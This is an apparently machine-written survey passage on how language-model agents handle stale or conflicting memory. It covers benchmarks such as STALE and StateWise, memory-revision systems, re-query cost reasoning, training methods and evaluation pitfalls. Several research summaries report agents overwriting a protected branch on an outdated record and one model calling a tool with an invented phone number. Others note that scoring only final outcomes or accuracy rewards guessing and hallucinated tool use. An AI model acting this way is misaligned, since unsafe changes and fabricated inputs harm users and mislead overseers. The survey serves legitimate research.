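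*MoM* (2026) shows the benefit of keeping conflicting reports until a later check can resolve them. In its test, two reports gave different locations for the same object, with no date or source to favour either one. A system that kept both reports until the check, then recorded the result, answered 97.9% of later questions correctly. A store that kept all the raw text but never recorded which report the check had confirmed answered 57.1% correctly. A diagnostic agent can use a live query as the later check.

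### Stronger models and live tools

The largest model in the room-booking test is much smaller than today's leading models, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published the same test on one of them. The closest evidence comes from Oh and colleagues, who gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the Wikipedia questions with swapped collection dates. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points, which could be chance. With invented facts and high reasoning effort, both models answered every question correctly with either arrangement of dates. At low effort, Claude's score fell by 14 points, mostly because it gave longer answers that didn't match the expected wording. Over 99% of those answers still included the right fact.

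Reasoning may account for some of this robustness. Turning it on for Qwen3.5 reduced the loss from 30 points to 11, but Nemotron-3-Nano, another reasoning model, still lost 52. Hu and Ramachandran also tried reasoning and found no improvement, but they give results only for the Benefit suite, where the models had no current value to weigh against the stale one, so those results can't show whether reasoning helps a model recognise a misleading date.

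GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did well when they could see the true edit time of each Wikipedia version and only had to ignore a second, irrelevant date. The stale note in the room-booking test had no true date, so a model couldn't have worked out when the observation was made, however carefully it read the note.

Other tests suggest that strong models still have trouble with outdated evidence. Ahmed and colleagues found that a single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right without it. But some versions of their prompt included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge. That instruction raised the share of overturned answers from 30% to 66% in one smaller model and from 37% to 75% in another, so it may also account for some of GPT-5.5's overturned answers.

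Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested models that could search the web. The best, GPT-5.4, answered 70% of questions about fast-changing facts correctly. The leading models were weakest at using evidence they had already found, especially when other pages contradicted it. Hu and colleagues found that in two earlier benchmarks nearly all the misleading documents were older than the correct one, so a model could succeed by always choosing the newest. Their own benchmark includes old claims that an unreliable source has republished under a new date.

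None of the models in the room-booking test could consult a calendar. The "authoritative tool" was a line of text in the prompt. This design makes the effect of each feature easy to measure, but it leaves out the most useful response to two conflicting records, which is to look up the booking again and check when it last changed.

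## Facts that later events silently invalidate: the STALE benchmark

In the room-booking test, two notes named different rooms for the same meeting, so a careful reader could see that one was wrong. Many outdated records are harder to spot because a later event makes them untrue but nobody corrects them, and the report of that event may not even mention the same subject. *STALE*, a benchmark published in May 2026, measures how often language models notice that such records are out of date.

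### A broken leg and a moved database

In the benchmark's main example, a user tells an assistant that they bike to work every day. Months later, the user says they broke a leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant that later suggests a cycling route has missed the obvious implication that the user can't ride with a broken leg.

The researchers call this an implicit conflict and define it by two conditions. First, given ordinary knowledge of the world, the new message makes a belief based on an earlier message untrue. Second, no message since the earlier one has explicitly denied or corrected that belief, or marked it as out of date. If the user had written "I no longer cycle", the conflict would be explicit.

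In a direct conflict, both messages concern the same fact. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a propagated conflict, the new message changes one fact, which makes a different fact untrue, as when the broken leg stops the bike commute.

The same thing can happen in a computer system. Suppose a note from March gives the address of the payment database as db-1, and a log entry from October records that a migration job finished copying the payment tables to db-7. If the payment program now uses db-7, the address in the note is wrong, which is a direct conflict. Another note rules out network distance as a cause of slow payments because the database is in the same building as the payment program. If db-7 is in another city, the migration has made that note wrong too, which is a propagated conflict.

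An agent that trusts the March note may also collect live evidence from the wrong machine. It checks db-1's memory, connections and disks, finds them normal and rules out the database as a cause. The readings are accurate and only seconds old, but the payment program no longer uses db-1.

Some implicit conflicts are less certain than the broken leg. In one example from *STALE*, a user who was used to life in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat. This suggests a move to the desert, but it could also describe a long holiday. The finished migration is similarly ambiguous, because engineers may copy a database weeks before they switch any programs to it.

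### Three questions about each change

The benchmark has 400 scenarios, half with direct conflicts and half with propagated ones. Language models wrote them, and at least one researcher reviewed each. The old and new messages are in two conversations placed among 48 unrelated ones, totaling about 150,000 tokens. The researchers filtered out unrelated conversations that might have revealed the change.

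Each scenario comes with three questions, or probes, for a total of 1,200. The database versions below are invented to show what the same probes would look like in a diagnosis:

| Probe | Cyclist | Payment database |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the old fact still holds | Does the user still cycle to the office? | Does the payment program still use db-1? |
| Presuppose the old fact | Since the user enjoys cycling to work, which new route would you suggest? | Since payments run on db-1, which of its disks should we check first? |
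| Give a task that depends on the change | How should I get to the office tomorrow? | Why are payments slow? |

Another language model graded the answers. It agreed with human graders on 95.8% of a sample of 240, and most of its errors were rejections of answers that people had accepted. A selection of the scores follows, with CUPMEM, the researchers' own memory system, in the last row:

| System | Direct: ask | Direct: presuppose | Direct: task | Propagated: ask | Propagated: presuppose | Propagated: task | Overall |
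|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 0% | 11% | 9.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 2% | 29% | 9% | 2% | 17% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% | 4% | 39% | 42% | 3.5% | 23% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 30% | 71% | 69% | 14% | 55% | 55.2% |
| LightMem, on GPT-4o-mini | 52.5% | 1% | 23.5% | 21.5% | 0.5% | 7.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMEM, on GPT-4o-mini | 91% | 78% | 32% | 89% | 75% | 43% | 68.0% |

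Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2%, the highest of the models without added memory software. It recognised 92% of the direct conflicts when asked directly, but corrected the mistake in only 30% of the same scenarios when the question assumed the old fact was still true. Propagated conflicts were harder on all three probes.

The low scores on the second probe may overstate the problem. The model reads "Since the user enjoys cycling to work" last, and could take it as news that the leg has healed. But an engineer's question during an incident can also contain an outdated assumption, and an agent that defers to it will investigate the wrong machine. Unlike the models in this test, the agent can check the assumption.

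### Retrieving the new evidence and following the old

A model can't use evidence it isn't given, so the researchers checked what LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems they tested, retrieved for each question. The 20 retrieved records included the new evidence 77.5% of the time for the first two probes and 67.8% for the third. When the new evidence was retrieved, LightMem still failed 56% of the direct questions, 99% of the questions that presupposed the old fact and 79% of the tasks.

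One reason is that LightMem searches by similarity. A question about the user's bike commute resembles the old message about cycling far more than the new one about a leg. The old evidence came first in the results for 88% of the direct questions, and the new evidence for 5%. In one scenario, the user had moved from Seattle to Austin. When asked directly, the system answered that the user now lived in Austin. When asked for resources in the user's Seattle neighbourhood, it retrieved the Seattle record first and the highest-ranked Austin record tenth, and gave advice about Seattle.

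The search order can't fully explain the failures, because the old evidence came first for only a quarter of the tasks, and most of those still failed. LightMem could also have fixed its records earlier, when it compared new evidence with the three most similar stored records. The relevant old record was among them 60.5% of the time, but the system identified it as outdated in only 3.3% of those cases. Both versions stayed in the store, with nothing to show which was current.

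GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and a stronger one might have used the same records better. Later tests of stronger models found a similar gap between noticing a conflict and acting on it. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on conflicts that the stored evidence could not settle. They were better at describing the conflict than at expressing suitable uncertainty or asking the question that would resolve it.

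As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published scores for the leading models under the benchmark's original conditions. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) included the benchmark in a broader comparison of memory systems, but it changed the prompts and grading, so its scores are not directly comparable with the original ones.

In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned the propagated conflicts into episodes in which one agent leaves a team, four others change the shared work, and the first agent returns with its old notes, much like an engineer coming back on shift. Their system, also called TRACE, first scans for later events that might undermine a note, then examines each suspicious pair. With Gemini 3 Flash it scored 88.8%, compared with 70.3% for the best of five simpler methods. It scored 52% with Qwen3.5-122B, compared with 30%, and 54% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash,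 compared with 27%. The choice of model therefore mattered at least as much as the method.

### CUPMEM: revising old records when new evidence arrives

Even if a model resolves a conflict correctly, both records remain in the store, and the next agent has to resolve it again. Correcting the store avoids this. Unlike Hu and Ramachandran, who knew in advance which note to remove, a working system has to find the stale record itself.

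CUPMEM does this work when new evidence arrives, before anyone has asked a question:

1. It extracts statements about the user's current situation and files each one under a fixed scheme of ten areas, such as health, work and transport.
2. It collects old records that the news might affect. These include records in the same area, records in areas that common sense connects to it, and a few from a general search.
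3. A language model decides whether each old record still holds, is stale, has a replacement, or has become unsafe to rely on with no known replacement.
4. When a question arrives, the system answers from the active records. If the question assumes a fact that CUPMEM has marked stale, the system blocks the assumption.

CUPMEM files the broken leg under health. Because health can affect transport, it also checks the record of the bike commute. It can mark how the user currently commutes as unknown, since the user has not said what replaced the bike.

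This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with the largest gains on questions that assumed the old fact was still true. On the practical tasks, CUPMEM scored 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without any memory software. A model can know that the user can't cycle and still write a poor travel plan, and GPT-4o-mini's small size may have limited how well CUPMEM used correct records.

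The method is also expensive, at about $0.37 per scenario compared with $0.02 for LightMem. In a smaller comparison by Xiong and colleagues, CUPMEM scored 81% and TRACE 59%, but CUPMEM used about two million tokens per episode, four times as many as TRACE and nine times as many as the simplest methods. An operations team would also need a different scheme, with areas such as addresses, software versions and connection limits instead of health and transport.

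### PACMI: following dependencies and keeping history

CUPMEM relies on a model's common sense to guess which records an event might affect. *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stores the connections explicitly, linking each record to the records that depend on it. Jon Doyle described a program built on this idea in 1979, the truth maintenance system, which withdraws a conclusion when the reasons for it fail. PACMI applies the idea to notes in ordinary language.

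When new evidence arrives, a language model compares it with the stored records and identifies any that it directly replaces. The system then follows the links outward from those records and gives every record one of four states. For the database migration, the result might look like this:

| Stored record | Connection to the migration | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Payments run on db-1 | The migration replaces it | Superseded |
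| Payments can open at most 50 connections | Inferred from the settings of db-1 | Needs verification |
| The team chose to limit checkout traffic to suit 50 connections | A decision that used the connection limit | Historical only |
| The product catalogue runs on db-1 | None | Active |

The last row shows why PACMI follows links rather than similarity. The catalogue note closely resembles the outdated payment note, but the migration doesn't affect it.

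PACMI keeps every record and changes the ranking to suit the question. It ranks active records highest and superseded ones lowest for questions about the present, but favours superseded and historical records for questions about the past. Someone reviewing an outage from June, for example, needs to know which database address the payment program used in June, even if that address is now wrong.

PACMI made three errors on 300 questions about 100 invented cases. The strongest alternative, which linked related notes but did not track whether they were valid, made 29. The whole difference came from questions that presupposed an outdated fact. A method that overwrote old records answered only 42% of the questions about the past correctly.

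Following the dependencies contributed less than the main result suggests. Without that step, errors rose from 3 to 11, which could be due to chance (p = 0.057). A separate check for outdated assumptions in each question mattered much more. Without it, errors on the 100 questions with such assumptions rose from 3 to 50. Each case had only six old records, and the model usually saw the new evidence directly, so it had little need for the dependency labels. The labels might matter more in a store with thousands of notes, but nobody has tested that.

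### StateWise: checking a record before acting on it

CUPMEM and PACMI can revise a record only if evidence of the change reaches the store, but an administrator may change a setting without leaving any message that an agent will read. When an agent is about to change something, StateWise checks the records behind the proposed action against the live environment.

In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) began by examining 100 real sessions with coding agents. They found 40 likely cases in which an agent kept acting on information despite evidence that it no longer applied, leading to a failed task, a correction by the user or an unsafe change. The count is approximate because a language model proposed the cases and the researchers then checked the cited messages and their order.

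In their main example, an agent's memory contains a record that a branch of a code repository is unprotected. The repository's policy has since changed, and nobody may overwrite the branch's history any more. The agent, relying on its record, proposes to do just that. StateWise then takes these steps:

1. It removes or changes one record at a time and has the agent plan again. If the plan changes, the agent was relying on that record.
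2. It checks whether each such record is still valid. For facts that a program can observe, it runs a query that changes nothing. For a developer's intentions, it asks the developer.
3. It corrects the stored record within the scope that the evidence supports, and keeps the old value and the evidence for the change.
4. The agent plans again from the corrected record. In this case, it opens a request for others to review its change.
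5. A separate check compares the new plan with the verified facts and the safety rules before the agent may act.

Peng and colleagues tested the system on 150 coding tasks, changing only one important record between conditions. In 25 of the tasks, the right response was to stop. The results with GPT-5.6 Sol were:

| Condition | Correct and safe outcome | At least one unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
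| Correct record | 80.7% | 0% |
| Wrong record | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Record removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong record, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

Removing the wrong record prevented most of the unsafe actions but restored little of the agent's ability to finish the work, because the agent still lacked the right value. Similarly, an agent that discards the old database address still has to find out where the payment program stores its data. In the room-booking test, by contrast, removing the stale note was enough because the correct room was already in the prompt.

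StateWise did better with a wrong record than the ordinary agent did with a correct one, so some of its advantage probably comes from other help, such as simulated developers' answers to its questions. There were no unsafe actions in 150 runs, but the true rate of unsafe actions could still be as high as about 2.4%.

The researchers also tried a much simpler remedy, explicitly instructing the agent to inspect the workspace and refresh relevant information. The agent did so in 105 of 150 runs, but only 42% of all runs ended correctly and safely, while StateWise reached 88.7% in the same comparison. The agent chose what to inspect and did not always choose the record its plan depended on.

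A corrected record kept helping after the first task. In 32 sequences of four tasks, the researchers cleared the conversation and workspace between tasks and kept only the stored memory. With StateWise, 92.7% of the later tasks succeeded, about the same as when the record was correct from the start. When the wrong record was left in place, 1% succeeded.

### When the correction is wrong

A wrong correction persists in the same way. If an agent marks the March address as outdated when the payment program still uses db-1, later agents will lose a true fact and may not know it ever existed.

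Whether to hide a doubtful record depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that acting on an outdated address wastes 30 minutes, rediscovering a hidden but correct address takes 10, and checking an address takes one. Let p be the chance that the address is outdated. Leaving the record active loses 30p minutes on average, and hiding it loses 10(1−p). Checking therefore takes the least time when p is between about 3% and 90%. For most doubtful records, the best label is PACMI's "needs verification", if somebody can do the check.

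Even a system with a low error rate can hide many true facts, because a single event usually affects only a few records. Suppose a store holds 200 records and a migration makes five of them untrue. A system that catches 90% of the outdated records and wrongly flags 5% of the others will hide four or five outdated records and about ten true ones. The benchmark for PACMI couldn't show this problem, because every record that depended on a replaced fact was itself out of date.

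The links are another source of error. The researchers gave PACMI the correct links, but a working system would have to discover them. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents StateGraph, which discovers links from text. It proposes links, then tests each one by asking a language model whether the second record would still hold if the first were false. Two notes about the same database may match in a similarity search but fail this test because neither depends on the other.

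StateGraph also looks for independent support before it invalidates a record. If this morning's configuration file confirms the limit of 50 connections, StateGraph keeps the limit even if the note from which somebody first inferred it is now stale. On 50 test cases, the system wrongly invalidated 5.2% of records. This rose to 19% without the test of each link, and to 25% when the researchers marked every dependent record as stale.

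Finding the links remains difficult. StateGraph scored 61.7% on a measure that combines the share of true links it found with the share of its links that were correct. Human annotators found the task hard too, agreeing only moderately on the type of dependency (a Cohen's kappa of 0.56). Errors also compound along a chain. If each of three links has an independent 80% chance of being real, the chance that all three are real is only 51%. In *ConvMemory v3* (2026), following learned links caught 68 to 80% of the records in artificial chains of outdated facts, compared with 6 to 11% when the system judged each record separately, but it also overturned some valid records.

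An invalidation can also go out of date. The cyclist's leg will heal, and engineers may reverse a migration that causes trouble. *STALE* doesn't test this, because each scenario has a single change and the researchers chose question dates on which the change still applied. If the store keeps superseded records, an agent can at least restore one.

### From personal assistants to running systems

The scenarios in *STALE* concern commutes, diets, friendships and other parts of daily life. No published test appears to have applied its method to logs and runbooks, so the claim that diagnostic agents would make the same mistakes is an inference. StateWise gives more direct support because its tasks involve repositories and software settings, but it tests whether an agent acts correctly on a project rather than whether it finds the cause of a failure. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) comes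 closer to silent changes in running software. Across 787 tasks, its benchmark, StaleWorld, alters the databases behind simulated versions of applications such as Gmail and Spotify without notice.

Diagnosis may be easier in some ways. Software often records its dependencies, so an agent can read which database a program connects to, whereas no file links a broken leg to a bike commute. The agent can also query the running system. But a busy service may produce millions of log entries a day, and the one that records a migration may share no words with the note it invalidates. An agent that searches its records for the payment database could easily find the March note and miss the migration. Reading the database's address from the payment program's current configuration would avoid the problem, because the agent would not need to find the migration log.

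## Training agents to notice elapsed time and replaced facts

Reading the database's address from the live configuration works only if the agent thinks to do it. Instructing it to do so may not be enough. In the StateWise experiment, agents told to refresh relevant information often refreshed the wrong thing. The alternative is to train the model to repeat an observation when enough time has passed and to drop a fact once a newer one has replaced it.

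### Call the tool again or reuse the answer

Suppose a user asks an assistant for the waiting time at a restaurant and later asks something that depends on it. After three seconds the assistant can reuse its answer, but after three hours it should check again. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, built a test from 1,864 conversations of this kind. Their 76 scenarios ranged from baggage rules, which rarely change, to server load. Each conversation came in three versions that differed only in the time before the last question. These gaps averaged three seconds, three minutes and three hours for the fastest-changing facts, and three minutes, three days and three months for the slowest.

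At least five people judged each version, either by choosing between calling the tool again and answering directly or by saying which way they leaned. The researchers kept only the 3,016 of the 5,592 versions on which people clearly agreed, so the test contains no borderline cases.

A model's score is the average of its accuracy when people wanted a new tool call and its accuracy when they didn't. A model that always makes a call, or never does, scores 50%. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. For most models, timestamps led to more tool calls whether or not people wanted one.

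The models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the elapsed times were similar, so they may use the number of turns to judge how old their information is. An agent with this habit might reread stable settings after a burst of quick queries, or trust an old reading after a long pause.

A reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. A longer prompt gave examples, such as a soil-moisture reading that is still good after five minutes but not after four days. This helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but hardly helped most other models.

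Training worked better. Cheng and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Each pair consisted of a tool call and a direct answer. They trained five models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, with one pass through 50 scenarios. All five improved greatly on the other 26, which the models had not seen, so they had learned more than a list of facts that change quickly. But the training labels record what people preferred, not whether the fact had changed or how much harm a mistake would have done.

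### Noticing the date and then ignoring it

An agent can work out that time has passed and still give outdated advice. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who books a medical check-up for 6 May and returns on 5 June to ask how to spend the evening. The study examined 346 answers, all for dates after the appointment, from four models that show their reasoning. In 342 cases, the reasoning included the fact that the date had passed. But 120 of the 346 answers treated the appointment as upcoming, and 116 of those contradicted the model's own reasoning. Two models produced 111 of the 116 contradictions, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced none.

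Putting the current date in the user's question reduced the error from 71 to 28 of 118 matched cases. Adding a line that stated whether the appointment date had passed reduced it from 73 to 0 of 123. But when Cheng and colleagues gave models the exact time elapsed, scores rose by at most 4 percentage points. Elapsed time probably helped less because a model told "12 minutes passed" must still judge how long a reading stays valid, a judgment that "this date has passed" makes unnecessary. Software around a diagnostic agent should therefore mark a reading as expired where it can, as well as showing its age.

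Even with a correct label, 54% of the answers contained wording associated with a completed appointment, although nothing in the record showed whether the user had attended. That count includes hedged wording. Similarly, an agent that learns a database migration's planned date has passed still has to check whether the migration happened.

### When a fresh query is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an old reading no longer holds, L the loss from the wrong diagnosis that would follow, and c the loss from making a new query. The expected loss from trusting the old reading is pL, so the agent should query again when c is less than pL.

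Suppose a query takes one minute and a wrong diagnosis wastes 40. The agent should then query whenever p is above 1/40, or 2.5%. Under the decay model used earlier, p reaches 2.5% when the reading's age is about a fortieth of the average time before such a fact changes. The table shows how old a reading can be before a new query pays for itself:

| Fact | Average time before it changes | Query 1 minute, mistake 40 minutes | Query 1 minute, mistake 4 hours | Query 20 minutes, mistake 40 minutes |
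|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fault is present | 30 minutes | 46 seconds | 8 seconds | 21 minutes |
| The connection limit | 6 months | 5 days | 18 hours | 4 months |
| The database that payments use | 3 years | 4 weeks | 5 days | 2 years |

A query that takes a minute can't return a reading less than eight seconds old. When a reading must be that recent, the agent should in practice repeat it just before reaching a conclusion.

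The table assumes that a new reading is always right and could change the diagnosis. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a check has value only if its result could change what the agent does. In the paper's example, a shipping address stored 60 days ago is good enough for sending routine documents but worth confirming before the agent ships something valuable.

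Suppose an agent wants to move payments to a backup database that a stored note lists as up to date, and the note has a 20% chance of being wrong. The agent can run a check that is right 90% of the time, or hand the decision to an engineer, which takes 10 minutes. The chance that the note is wrong falls to 2.7% if the check passes and rises to 69% if it fails.

- If a mistake would cost 12 minutes, the expected loss is about 8 minutes even after a failed check. That is less than the 10 minutes for an engineer, so the agent would go ahead either way and the check is pointless.
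- If a mistake would cost ten hours, the expected loss is about 16 minutes even after a passed check. The agent should call the engineer without running the check.
- Between about 14 minutes and six hours, the result can change the decision, so the check is worth running if it is cheap enough.

Models can apply such rules when they have the probabilities. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on a game in which one of three boxes holds a prize and every look inside a box shrinks the reward. The model followed the best strategy in 23% of games without the probabilities and 94% with them. The 94% result shows that even a small model can do the comparison, though nobody could reliably find the best strategy without the probabilities. For a diagnostic agent, software could estimate them from records of how often each kind of fact has changed.

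### Rewarding a check before a conclusion

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely, so the result depends on how attempts are scored. Ghosh and colleagues warn that scoring accuracy alone can reward guessing. If a right answer gets 1 point and both a wrong answer and "not enough evidence" get 0, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than "not enough evidence".

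*StateAlign* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) rewards the steps before the answer as well. It edits recorded conversations to create five situations. In one, the agent has everything it needs. In the others, it must ask the user for something, fetch something with a tool, decline because no suitable tool exists, or stop because the task is finished. An agent that acts before it has the information it needs receives no reward, and unnecessary tool calls reduce the reward.

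Each token of the agent's reasoning and actions also gets a second score. A fixed copy of the original model estimates how likely the token is in the actual situation and in a paired situation that calls for a different action. If the agent lacks an order number but reasons as if it had one, those words lose credit even when the attempt succeeds. This addresses a gap like the one Su and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B. Before training, the model recognised a missing value in 95% of its responses but asked the user for it in only 65%. In one case it decided to ask for a phone number, then called the tool with an invented number.

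After training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a test of multi-step tool use rose from 45.5% to 55.2%. On a separate test without tools, its rate of hallucinated tool use fell from 59.8% to 56.1%. Training on task outcomes alone raised that rate to 62.2%, and the same pattern appeared in a smaller and a larger model. A model can therefore get better at finishing tasks while hallucinating more.

The five situations involve missing rather than stale information. Researchers could adapt the method to stale evidence by pairing a case in which a reading is one minute old with a case in which the same reading is one hour old, but Lu and colleagues did not try this.

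*DataTrace* (2026) proposes a reward for root cause analysis that would track whether an agent had collected the smallest set of observations that separates the true cause from every decoy before it named a cause. If a slowdown could come from a faulty release or from exhausted connections, that set might include the error rate on each release and the number of open connections. The proposal is exploratory, and it requires faults whose causes and decoys the designers already know. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published results for a diagnostic agent trained this way.

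### Learning to replace an old fact

Looking again helps only if the agent then uses the new value. Patel (2026) tested this in *Supersede* with an agent that read a conversation one session at a time and kept notes of at most 300 characters. The agent had to answer from its notes because it couldn't reread the conversation. On 78 questions about facts that changed during realistic chats, GPT-5.4 answered 92% correctly with the whole conversation in view and 77% from its notes.

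Many of the errors occurred because the notes no longer contained the fact. For example, when asked where someone called Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 answered that it had no information about her. The test therefore measures how well a model keeps short notes as well as whether it uses the current value over an old one. In a smaller test of GPT-4.1 mini on 25 questions, accuracy fell from 68% to 28% when the conversations were 24 times as long, and it stayed at 28% when the notes could also be 24 times as long.

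Patel then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 2,000 artificial conversations. In a typical one, the user says they have settled in Chicago, mentions a later move to Atlanta among unrelated remarks, and then asks which city they live in. The model attempted each conversation eight times. An answer earned 1 point if it contained the current value and 0 otherwise, and training favoured the attempts that scored above the average for that conversation. The training software can also penalise answers that give the old value, but Patel did not use this penalty in the reported run.

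The average reward on the artificial conversations rose from 0.66 to 0.97. Training then stopped because nearly every attempt succeeded, which left no differences between attempts to learn from. On the 78 realistic questions, which the model had never seen, correct answers rose from 7 (9.0%) to 13 (16.7%).

This is a gain of six questions in a single training run. If the trained model kept all seven answers it had previously got right, a gain this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If it lost one of them, that rises to 7%. Every question concerned a fact that had changed, so better note-keeping of any kind would have raised the score. The result suggests that such training can transfer to realistic conversations, but the model was still wrong five times out of six.

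### Habits that training can teach by mistake

In Patel's example conversations, the latest statement about a fact is always correct. A model could therefore score perfectly by learning to always choose the newest statement, which would make it easier to mislead with a false date like those in the Memory Trust Gap experiment. The optional penalty wouldn't prevent this, because it also treats every earlier value as wrong. Training data would need cases where the newest record is a late copy of an old one, or where engineers have reversed a change.

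Training can also produce an agent that queries too much. If queries carry no penalty, more of them can only help, so the reward has to include one, though even that may not be enough. Ding and colleagues trained an agent to read data files whose format it had to guess from the filename or test for. The trained agent always tested before running its code, even though the penalty for testing varied. When they also gave it estimated probabilities for each format, it adapted to the penalty, although its average reward rose by only 3.5%. *ToolGate* (2026) points out that this is hard to learn partly because a single run shows what happened after a call or after skipping it, but never both.

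Unnecessary tool calls use up resources and can also lead to worse results. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), four of the seven models tested made redundant tool calls and performed worse. One safeguard, used in *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026), is to allow a check only when its priority exceeds a threshold and the agent has not reached a fixed limit on checks. But the agent can reach that limit before it gets to the record that matters. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) studies this problem in a setting where an agent sees the newer version of a record only if it uses one of its limited checks on it.

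A model may also learn to rely on patterns in the test data. In the data from Cheng and colleagues, gaps of a few seconds occur only as the shortest gap for fast-changing facts, and gaps of months occur only as the longest gap for slow-changing facts. A model could probably get many of these cases right from the length of the gap alone. Cases with gaps of minutes, hours or days are more informative because the right choice depends on what the fact is.

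Finally, later training can make an agent less careful. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents use temporary links and access tokens before they expire and copy them without alteration. GPT-5 succeeded in 71% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 48% and GPT-5.2 in 75%, although according to the paper the three share an underlying model and differ only in later training. Most of GPT-5.1's extra failures involved altered content rather than expiry, so the drop doesn't show that it became worse at tracking time.

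### Putting the rule in code

A rule enforced in code still applies when the model is replaced. Diviner's software already controls what may enter the evidence record. Similar software could check each reading's age against a limit for that kind of fact, and block a diagnosis until the agent has repeated any expired query. *PreAct* (2026) builds such a check into repeated computer tasks. Its agent replays a saved procedure but compares the live screen with what it expects before every action. The tests in *ContractBench* also support using code for timing. Telling an agent why its previous attempt had failed helped with some altered content but not with expired items. *ContractBench* suggests giving software expiry times that it can read directly.

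Time limits on stored data work only as well as the person setting them can predict change. *ChurnBench* (2026) compared data that software never refreshed with data that it refreshed on a schedule, using a different interval for each kind of fact. Over 28 days, the schedule prevented errors from stale data. But contract terms had a 30-day limit, so the software never refreshed them during the test and would have missed a contract that changed on the second day. A programmer can add a rule that every deployment invalidates earlier readings, but the rule works only for deployments that the software can detect.

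Strict rules also stop some useful work. Wang and colleagues, who gave the shipping example, built a gate that estimates the risk of each proposed action and decides whether the agent should proceed, check or decline. In their test on one simulated set of apps, the gate cut harmful actions from 19% to 8% of the cases it could assess, but the share of tasks completed fell from 35.5% to 28%. The gate also relies partly on a language model to identify which stored facts an action depends on, so it can't check a fact that the model overlooks.

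Code works best for exact comparisons, such as whether the agent took a reading before or after the last deployment. The model still has to notice when an email from a payment company has made a runbook step wrong.

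## How to test whether an agent weighs old and new evidence well

A team that adds a freshness rule to its diagnostic agent, in code or by training, may not learn whether the rule works from the usual test, which counts correct diagnoses on a set of faults. An agent that copies a past incident without checking it will also be correct whenever the old cause has returned.

### Two agents with the same score

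Consider two invented agents that receive one precedent for every fault. A matching precedent has the same symptoms and the same cause as the present fault. A misleading one has the same symptoms but a different cause. The agents' accuracy might be:

| | Copier | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| No precedent | 60% | 70% |
| Matching precedent | 80% | 76% |
| Misleading precedent | 30% | 66% |
| Ordinary test, 90% of precedents match | 75% | 75% |
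| After a redesign, 50% of precedents match | 55% | 71% |

The ordinary test doesn't distinguish the two agents. After engineers redesign part of the system, old causes become a less reliable guide to new faults, and the copier's score drops by 20 points while the checker's drops by four.

Agents often reach the right answer without the evidence for it. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, GPT-5 named the right component and type of fault without collecting the evidence to confirm them in 33% of cases on a web shop and 29% on a ticket-booking system. The researchers read 100 such investigations by three models. In 73, the agent had stopped at a revealing error message without tracing its source, and in 22 it had guessed while other causes were still possible. In the other five, the agent had established the cause by a route that the scoring rules didn't include. These agents had no earlier cases to copy.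 An old report that names a likely cause could make agents even more likely to stop early.

The design of a test can let agents take shortcuts. Tacheny (2026), in *From Structured Graphs to Unstructured Evidence*, gave four models nine invented incidents, all involving a faulty shared database. Tacheny points out that an agent that always blamed the database would identify the faulty equipment in every incident but one, because that one also involved a second faulty machine. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected similar problems from other tests, including coding agents that found solutions in later versions of the code. They argue that evaluators need to read what agents did as well as count successes.

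### How three benchmarks treat time

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in charge of a running system in which faults come and go. *Cloud-OpsBench* instead records each incident once and answers an agent's queries from the recording. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) gives models only written descriptions of past incidents.

| | SRE-Marathon | *Cloud-OpsBench* | CloudIR-Bench |
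|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | About 60 faults per run, on three applications | 754 faults of 57 types, on two applications | 950 public reports from five cloud services |
| What the agent sees | All alerts so far, its own saved files, live telemetry and code | Recorded answers from 12 diagnostic tools | The incident's title and a summary |
| What earns points | Grouping alerts, naming the cause, repairing it in time | The right component and fault type; a separate score for evidence | Wording similar to the engineers' account |
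| Main result | Best score 41.3 out of 100 | Best accuracy 78% and 68% | 26.4% of sampled causes correct |
| Misleading old evidence | A side effect, because alerts outlast their faults | None planted | None planted |

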